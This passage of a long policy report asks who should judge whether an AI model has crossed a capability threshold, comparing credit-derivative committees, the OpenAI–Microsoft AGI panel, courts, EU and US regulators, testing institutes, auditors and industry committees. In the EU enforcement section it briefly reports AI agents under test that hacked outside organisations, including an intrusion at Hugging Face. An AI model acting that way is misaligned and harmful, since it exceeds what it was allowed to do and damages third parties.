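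A rewrite only works before the parties know who will benefit, as when dealers agreed to the committees in 2009. Once Ardagh's notes had become shares, any wording would have helped either Arini or Tresidor and hurt the other. Dealers have another reason to support a rewrite, because they earn money from trading and would lose that income if their customers gave up on the product.

### Would anyone put the same pressure on AI companies?

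Swaps on AI companies' debts are now heavily traded, but they cannot do this job because they pay when a company defaults, not when its model is dangerous. Hedgeweek reported that by October 2026, protection on Oracle's debt cost 3.22% a year, more than twice its January price. The surge in trading between July and September overlapped with OpenAI's two rulings on Astra, but that is very weak evidence of a connection. OpenAI was not among the seven companies, and AI-related borrowing had risen to an estimated $466 billion so far that year, from $101 billion in the same period of 2025. Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) pointed to rising interest rates and doubts about whether data centres would pay for themselves.

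Even a clear price reaction to a threshold ruling would be hard to interpret. A ruling that a model has crossed a threshold may mean delay and expense, but it also shows that the model is very capable, so an investor might reasonably buy the company's shares on the news. When Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, some may have seen this as a warning and others as a selling point. A rise or fall in the share price would therefore not show whether investors trusted the ruling.

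Customers have mixed interests too. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software wants to be safe from attackers with the same model, but it also wants the model to answer its questions. CDS buyers don't have this conflict because they are buying only protection. If customers leave a developer that rules cautiously for one that rules leniently, competition will make rulings worse.

Someone could create a contract that paid out if a developer ruled that its model had crossed a threshold. Its price would give outsiders a rough forecast of what the company would announce, not of whether the model was dangerous. If traders believed that a model was above the threshold but that the company would never admit it, the contract would be cheap. The contract would be more useful if an independent panel made the ruling. But employees would know the test results early and could profit by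 trading on them, and large bets would give people a new reason to influence the panel.

Insurers probably come closest to sharing the CDS traders' incentive to improve the wording. An insurer that covered a customer against attacks using AI would have to decide what the policy covered, and the customer would want to know too. After a disputed claim, the insurer could change the policy or its price at the next renewal. The policy might, for example, require the model's developer to have an outside evaluator confirm its threshold rulings. Buying from a developer that refused would then cost more.

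Most of the people at risk could not apply this pressure themselves. Someone harmed by an engineered disease has probably never bought an insurance policy or access to a model, so they cannot ask for a discount when a framework leaves "significantly" undefined. Groups such as the Midas Project and METR already press for clearer wording on the public's behalf, but a developer can ignore them without losing sales.

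## The expert panel that was to verify AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft

From October 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, then its largest investor, called for independent experts to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. The panel resembled a determinations committee, but it seems never to have met. The clause dealt with commercial rights rather than safety, but unlike safety thresholds, it involved a counterparty that would lose money if the developer ruled too generously in its own favour.

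### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019. It planned to pay for its computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The licence would not cover AGI, and OpenAI said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so the exclusion was presumably meant to stop one investor from controlling AGI.

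Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause at the time, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause became a bigger risk as Microsoft built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) described reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one impressive model.

### Two definitions

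OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves a lot open, including how to measure "most". If AI outperformed people in jobs that employ 40% of workers but pay 55% of all wages, it would meet the definition when work is measured by wages but not by number of workers.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did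 the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are debatable. But the Charter's definition seems closest to the economic family, so a panel using it might have struggled to reach a verdict.

The contract may have used a different test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's definition, not a replacement. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so AGI was probably years away under either reading of the contract.

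The $100 billion test is imprecise because it depends on the systems' "ability to generate" that much. An accountant can check whether OpenAI has earned $100 billion, but to judge whether its systems could, someone has to forecast their profits and choose a period. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would meet the threshold over 20 years but not over ten.

### What depended on the panel

In October 2025, as part of a wider restructuring, the companies agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what would change at that point and what would not:

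| Right or duty | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, including for models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | At AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
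| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI |

The announcement was inconsistent about the trigger. Some rights would end when the panel verified AGI, one limit would end when OpenAI declared it, and the exclusive rights would last simply "until" AGI. Microsoft told investors the next day that the revenue share and exclusive rights would last until AGI or through 2030, but OpenAI's announcement gave no final year for either. The full contract may have been clearer, but the companies did not publish it.

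Microsoft's biggest risk under the original clause was that a declaration of AGI would put the new technology outside its licence. The 2025 terms removed that risk by letting Microsoft keep access to the models whatever the panel found, so the panel's finding mainly affected payments, exclusivity and research secrets.

These were still worth a lot of money, and the two companies' interests were mostly opposed. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. If a finding of AGI had saved OpenAI $10 billion in payments, Microsoft would have lost that amount but might have gained about $2.7 billion through its shares. The two sides of a credit default swap don't usually have this kind of offset.

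### Compared with a credit committee

The technology site TechRadar noted that the announcement left open who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and how they would decide. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought OpenAI's board had a "huge conflict of interest" and welcomed the change, but wondered how a panel could define AGI when the companies could not. The panel would presumably have applied the definition in the contract, which outsiders couldn't read.

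| | Credit determinations committee | AGI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who could start a case | Anyone with a relevant contract | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
| Judges | Named trading firms | Unnamed experts |
| Criterion | Published definitions | Unpublished definition |
| Evidence | Public, or fit to publish | Not disclosed |
| Votes needed | 80% | Not disclosed |
| If the judges disagreed | External review | Not disclosed |
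| Contracts affected | All those on the standard terms | One partnership |

The two companies also did not say how long the panel would have, or whether OpenAI could try again a month after a "no".

Some of this secrecy was reasonable. A credit committee's ruling binds thousands of firms, but the AGI panel's finding would have bound only two companies, and both could have seen the evidence and argued about it in private. Keeping the evidence private would have let the panel examine an unreleased model. Secrecy would work less well for a safety threshold, because the people with the most to lose from a bad ruling could not see the evidence or argue about it.

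OpenAI had a reason to claim it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have looked for every weakness in that claim. Under its safety framework, OpenAI has the opposite incentive, to find that a model falls below a threshold. It might have had to persuade the panel that a model could do most economically valuable work while telling the public that the same model was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Both could be true, but Microsoft's lawyers would surely have quoted the model's system card as evidence against the AGI claim.

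The panel's biggest weakness was probably that it existed to rule on a single event. Its first case would have been its hardest, and it would have had no earlier rulings to guide it. Unlike a credit committee, it also might not have had to consider how its decision would affect later ones.

Choosing the experts could itself have caused a dispute. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, would have understood the models, but Anthropic was a rival of OpenAI, and Microsoft had invested $5 billion in Anthropic too.

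### The end of the trigger

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that included up to $50 billion from Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed.

Two months later, on 27 April, they replaced the agreement. OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms:

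- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Microsoft's.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

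The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, read it the same way. That is clearly right for the payments, and the exclusive rights ended immediately, so AGI no longer affects either. The announcement also did not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods or the limits on its computing power. AGI could still affect these under the private contract, but this seems unlikely, since the companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership.

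### Why the companies preferred fixed terms

The companies' stated reasons were simplicity and greater predictability. They did not say that the panel was unworkable, so any fuller explanation is inference.

One likely reason is that neither company had much faith in the concept of AGI. In 2025 quotations collected by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, a contract that depends on the day AGI arrives will always be hard to apply, because no distinct event marks that day.

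Money was probably important too. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) put the cap on OpenAI's payments at $38 billion and expected OpenAI to reach it around 2028. OpenAI was then planning to list its shares at a value of nearly $1 trillion. Buyers of those shares would want to know how much the company owed Microsoft, and it would be awkward to say in a prospectus that the amount depended on an expert panel's judgment of OpenAI's models.

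The cap also does part of the old clause's job. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, for example, it reaches the cap after earning $190 billion:

$38 billion ÷ 20% = $190 billion

The faster OpenAI grows, the sooner it stops paying. Great success therefore still ends its payments early, but an accountant can determine when they have ended.

Agreeing on a price for the trigger may have been hard. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year for five years, but the payments stop after the second year if the panel verifies AGI then. OpenAI would pay $20 billion in total with AGI and $50 billion without it. If both companies put the chance of AGI at 50%, the expected total is $35 billion, and both might accept that as a fixed sum to avoid the risk. But if OpenAI thinks the chance is 80%, it expects to pay only $26 billion, and if Microsoft thinks it is 20%, it expects to receive $44 billion,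 so neither would be happy with $35 billion.

It probably helped that the companies had other things to trade. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon, though it took no legal action. The new terms let OpenAI use any cloud provider, which removed most of the grounds for that dispute. Microsoft also had assured access to the models. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* quotes Nadella telling analysts that Microsoft had royalty-free access to a frontier model until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it".

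Two companies can drop a trigger whenever they both want to, but the thousands of firms that trade credit default swaps cannot easily do that, which is one reason they need a committee. Fixed dates also suit payments much better than safety commitments. A promise to add safeguards on 1 January 2028 would be too late if a model became dangerous in 2027, and needlessly expensive if none had become dangerous by 2028.

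### Courts that were asked about AGI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had fallen out with the company, sued it in California in 2024 and tried to get the court to make the ruling. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. This would have been difficult to establish, because a Google DeepMind paper had placed the leading language models at "Emerging", the lowest of its five levels of AGI, and GPT-4 did not come close to outperforming people at most valuable work.

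The court never decided the question. Musk withdrew the case on 11 June 2024, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it, as Siegler noted. The withdrawal left him free to sue again.

His later federal case went to trial in 2026, but it was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information wrote that AGI was always present in the trial but never discussed directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

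The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. The court also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though DW reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk had sued too late was a question of fact. No court appears to have ruled on whether any model is AGI.

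Amazon's investment could conceivably raise the question again. Before the deal was final, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching an AGI milestone. Later filings confirm that a listing would oblige Amazon to invest the rest. They also mention a second trigger, but its definition is hidden in the public version, according to GeekWire.

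Altman said at the time that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden milestone was something other than AGI. GeekWire may well be right, but the remark doesn't rule out a deal in which a payment falls due at AGI. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028. Until then, either company can ask a court to enforce the agreement, and both have waived a jury trial. If the milestone is AGI and the companies disagree about whether OpenAI has reached it, a judge may have to decide.

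## Regulators, auditors and industry bodies as judges of AI thresholds

Judges have so far avoided deciding whether a model is AGI, and as of December 2026 no outside body has the job of ruling on whether a model has crossed a company's own capability threshold. A regulator, a government testing institute, a private auditor or a committee of AI companies could take on that job. Regulators have the most legal power, but American states and the European Union ask theirs to decide quite different questions.

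### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they decide whether a model has reached them. The state does not set the thresholds or test any models. Its Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer breaches its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it.

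The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model is below a threshold, and an outside tester later shows that it is above. The Attorney General would have to argue that the company's ruling was unreasonable or dishonest, not just wrong. A court might have to examine what the model could do, but only to decide whether the company had misled anyone.

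The vague wording of many frameworks makes even this limited job difficult, as Stelling and colleagues concluded.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone would have had to judge the model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban. According to her announcement, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She announced a start date of 1 January 2027, so the act's requirements are not yet in force.

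According to Anterola and colleagues, both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under either state's law without reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

The fines are small for companies of this size. If a one-month release delay would cost a developer $200 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.5% of that. Embarrassment and legal costs probably deter companies more than the fines do.

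A federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would go further. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that maximum rate, the fines for a single violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

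### The EU's own threshold

The EU's AI Act contains a capability threshold that an outsider rules on. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the computing limit or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer has not reported. A developer that objects to such a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must offer new reasons.

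This combines a precise test with a broad description, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer once a model meets the test. Both seem sensible when a missed crossing is the worse error. But the ruling only determines whether the developer has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, not whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

The computing limit may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the extra duties would apply to about five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the limit within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the limit or make it easier for developers to contest.

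### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and can make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing.

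Outside evaluators usually get much less than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often have limited access and information, and little time.

If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. *Article 93* of the same edition also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an apparent breach of the act and a risk of serious damage.

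The maximum fine, set out in the Commission's text of *Article 101*, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 3% = €500 million

A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. If obeying the rules would cost it €200 million, breaking them would cost more on average once the chance of the maximum fine was above about 22%. Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

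Unlike either state, the Commission can therefore reach its own conclusion about what a model can do and act on it. But it would decide whether the model posed a systemic risk in the EU, not whether it had crossed a company's threshold. That may be an advantage, because the Commission would not have to work out what a company meant by "significantly help".

If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding. The developer could not then drop the promise just by publishing a new version of its safety framework.

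A developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The court can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a law firm's copy of part of the text. Traders who lose a credit ruling have no comparable protections. But cases in EU courts often take years, and anyone who thinks the Commission was too lenient would probably struggle to bring one.

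### Who can put a question to the AI Office

The EU has a panel of 60 independent experts. Under the Commission's text of *Article 90*, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" asking it to look at a model if they suspect that the model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This partly solves the problem that nobody has a financial reason to ask whether a model has become dangerous.

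An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, and not voting has the same effect as voting against. The AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert, and can close it without acting (Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025)).

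In the credit market, a signed question needs the support of only one of 15 voting members to get onto the agenda. The EU drafters wanted alerts to require a majority because an alert could have serious consequences for a developer. A majority seems too strict for a step that only asks the AI Office to investigate, and ten votes might be enough to keep out frivolous alerts.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Neither channel entitles its users to a ruling.

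### The code of practice

Developers can show they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant ones have signed. The code leaves threshold rulings to the company. A signatory defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based mainly on capabilities. It then decides which tier a model has reached, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

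But the AI Office sees each company's reasoning. A company must send the office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, the company must also send a report that justifies the decision and describes what would make the justification fail. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, which should give the office some warning of difficult cases.

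CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that companies still choose how much risk to accept, but thought that setting the criteria in advance would stop them from adjusting their tolerance before a release. That seems optimistic, because the code lets companies update their frameworks. They must log the changes and give reasons, but the code does not appear to stop them from changing the rules for a model that is about to come out. CSET also criticised how little the public will see, since companies have to publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances.

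Signatories of the code agree to interpret all its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, whereas a credit committee cannot use the purpose of a contract to override clear words. This makes it harder for a company to exploit a gap in the code's drafting, but also makes the AI Office's decisions harder to predict. That seems a good trade-off for rules this new.

### Enforcement since August 2026

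According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mills wrote that more than 30 companies received requests, but gave the date as 1 September.

The first real test of the EU's AI rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner,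 Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but confirmed that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

Lawyers dispute whether the act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both models were still being tested. If the exemption applies, the Commission has little power over a model until it is close to the market. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this would be a large gap. The code of practice covers development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

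Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December there was no public sign that it had done so, fined a developer, or ruled on what a particular model could do.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes these as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they are not enough. One critic of this approach, an association of small technology firms, complained of Europe's "silence" after an autonomous intrusion in July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

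The office may not have the staff to do much more. The code's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The drafters also complained that constant deadlines left nobody at the office free to follow frontier developments. People who want the regulation to succeed are therefore raising what is probably the most serious objection to having a regulator rule on thresholds.

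The case for a regulator is mostly about legitimacy. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, because everyone bears the risk. They noted that makers of food and medicines are not the sole judges of their own products. They called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond.

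### Government testing institutes

Britain's testing institute, AISI, probably knows more about dangerous capabilities than any regulator, but it has no regulations to enforce. It has said since its early days that it is not a regulator and that developers are responsible for their own release decisions. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also mainly a testing and standards body. In 2025 the center published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

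These institutes' findings provide most of what is needed for a threshold ruling, but the developer decides what the findings mean for its own thresholds.

The code's drafters admired how AISI recruits. The institute uses its own head-hunters, pays technical staff much more than the government normally does, and has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A testing institute is therefore more likely than most outsiders to understand what it is judging. Newman and colleagues wanted such institutes also to help set thresholds and to warn when models come close to them.

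However, AISI needs developers to cooperate. Anthropic was able to release Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. If AISI started to issue rulings that delayed products, developers would have more reason to withhold their models, and the public might get neither AISI's findings nor its rulings. A legal right of access would fix this, but it would make the institute more like a regulator, and some companies might become less candid with its staff.

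A government institute is also not entirely neutral. Ministers may want a national company to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and intelligence agencies may value a model that is good at breaking into computers. These interests could sway a ruling in either direction and would be hard for outsiders to see.

### Private auditors

Governments could license private firms to judge whether a threshold was crossed. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire and pay one of these regulators. The government would oversee the regulators and could revoke their licences.

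SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have created a voluntary scheme in which the Attorney General licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a reason to take part, but it would also have weakened one of the few pressures on them to be careful. If a certifier was too lenient, people harmed by its mistake could have found it harder to get compensation.

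A third proposal draws on financial auditing. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI to promote outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the short outside tests common today. At the highest, auditors would have enough access to rule out deception by the company. They would examine the company's whole approach to safety as well as individual models. AVERI hoped that insurers, investors and customers would demand such audits even where the law did not.

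These schemes differ in how well they handle auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them. A government with the power to revoke licences can punish a lenient auditor, but it first has to notice the leniency, which requires much of the expertise it was relying on auditors to provide.

The EU's rules for independent experts avoid most of this problem. The Commission appoints the experts and may draw them from a standing list. A developer can object to an expert but does not choose one. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared owners or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The equivalent period for reviewers of credit rulings is three years. Even 12 months would raise questions about SecureBio, METR and Irregular, which have all tested or assessed frontier models recently. Such links do not automatically exclude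 an expert, which is sensible when there are so few experienced evaluators.

Industry opposition to compulsory outside assessment grew during the drafting of the EU code. Interface, a European think tank, considered this arguably the most contentious measure, but thought outside assessments were essential for protecting the public and would also help European innovation. Under the final code, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe. The company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

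Auditors also need a definite standard to audit against. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government advice that thresholds should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them. Few current thresholds would pass that test. Auditors would also have little internal auditing to build on at the companies, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks they scored a zero for involving internal auditors.

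Pistillo suggested replacing broad thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw and moving through a network undetected. Every company would use the same list, and an auditor could check each ability separately, but someone would still have to decide how many of them would be dangerous together.

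### A committee of AI companies

Pistillo thought standards bodies should draw up the list, and that the Frontier Model Forum could begin by finding some agreement among developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023 to work together on safety. It does not rule on models, but a committee of its members would most closely resemble the committees that decide credit events.

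Such a committee would have more expertise than any other candidate. It could also address a problem that the companies acknowledge. Anterola and colleagues quoted Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which one careful developer cannot control the overall risk. A shared ruling would at least apply the same standard to everyone who joined.

Newman and colleagues objected that industry initiatives are not necessarily independent, because nearly all their funding comes from the leading developers. Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals vote that a company's model has crossed a threshold and this delays its release, they have jointly kept a competing product off the market.

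Two US Supreme Court decisions show why this is risky. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The association rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the court still refused to protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

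Companies can still set safety standards together. Courts are more tolerant if the process is open and keeps members with a stake in the result from controlling it, and if each company remains free to make its own decisions. But the credit committees are useful because their rulings bind everyone, which conflicts with that last condition.

The credit market has also faced antitrust cases. In 2015, 12 banks, ISDA and the data company Markit agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors. The investors alleged that the banks had worked together to keep credit default swaps off exchanges, where trading would have been cheaper. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the case was not about the determinations committees' rulings. But it shows that customers can see joint control of a market's institutions as collusion. In a parallel European case, ISDA and Markit promised in 2016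 to license data that exchanges needed, including the final auction price, and to keep the banks out of those licensing decisions.

An AI committee would probably be more exposed to conflicts of interest than a determinations committee, because a ruling on a threshold directly affects what a competitor can sell. A ruling on a credit event moves money between traders but doesn't stop any bank from selling swaps.

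On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim may well fail, because executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But if the companies sat on a committee and voted to delay one another's models, the agreement would be easy to prove.

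Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

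Antitrust guidance could make it safer for developers to share test methods or warn each other about a new danger. It would help much less with binding rulings, because it does not stop private lawsuits. A waiver written only for discussions would not cover rulings either. A broader waiver might, but it could also protect companies that agreed to clear each other's models. If Congress wanted a joint committee, it would make more sense to have a regulator supervise it and give the votes to people who do not work for developers. The companies could still supply evidence and explain their tests.

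### The four candidates compared

The ratings in this table are judgments, and they describe the strongest existing example of each type of body, where there is one. The example for regulators is the EU's AI Office, and for testing institutes it is AISI.

| | Regulator | Testing institute | Licensed auditor | Committee of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | High, apart from political pressure | Fairly high, but needs developers' goodwill | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Low |
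| Expertise | Growing, but short of staff | High | Varies, with few experienced firms | Highest |
| Speed | Slow for final decisions, faster for urgent measures | Days or weeks | Probably weeks | Fast if members agree |
| Access to private evidence | A legal right, though perhaps not during testing | Voluntary | By contract, or by law under some proposals | Poor, since rivals would not want to share secrets |
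| Power to bind | Strong within its territory | None | None without a law or contract | Members only, with a serious antitrust risk |

The committee would have poor access to evidence. Its members would know a lot about AI in general, but each would have seen only its own unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, would be very unlikely to let Google's staff examine Astra's weights. The credit committees avoid this problem because they work from public documents.

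Some of these bodies can make up for each other's weaknesses. The AI Office has a legal right to access but too few specialists, and the EU's rules let it appoint outside experts to do the testing. An evaluator that normally needs a developer's permission could then use the Commission's powers, and the Commission would make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

Territory is a harder problem, because an order to withdraw a model from the EU does not bind the developer elsewhere. CSET thought that training costs would discourage companies from making a separate model for Europe, so the EU's standards might affect everyone. This is plausible for testing and paperwork, which a company has to do only once, but less convincing for an adverse ruling, because the developer could keep the model out of Europe and go on selling it in the United States. Withdrawal would do little to protect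 Europeans from a biological weapon made with the model's help in the United States.
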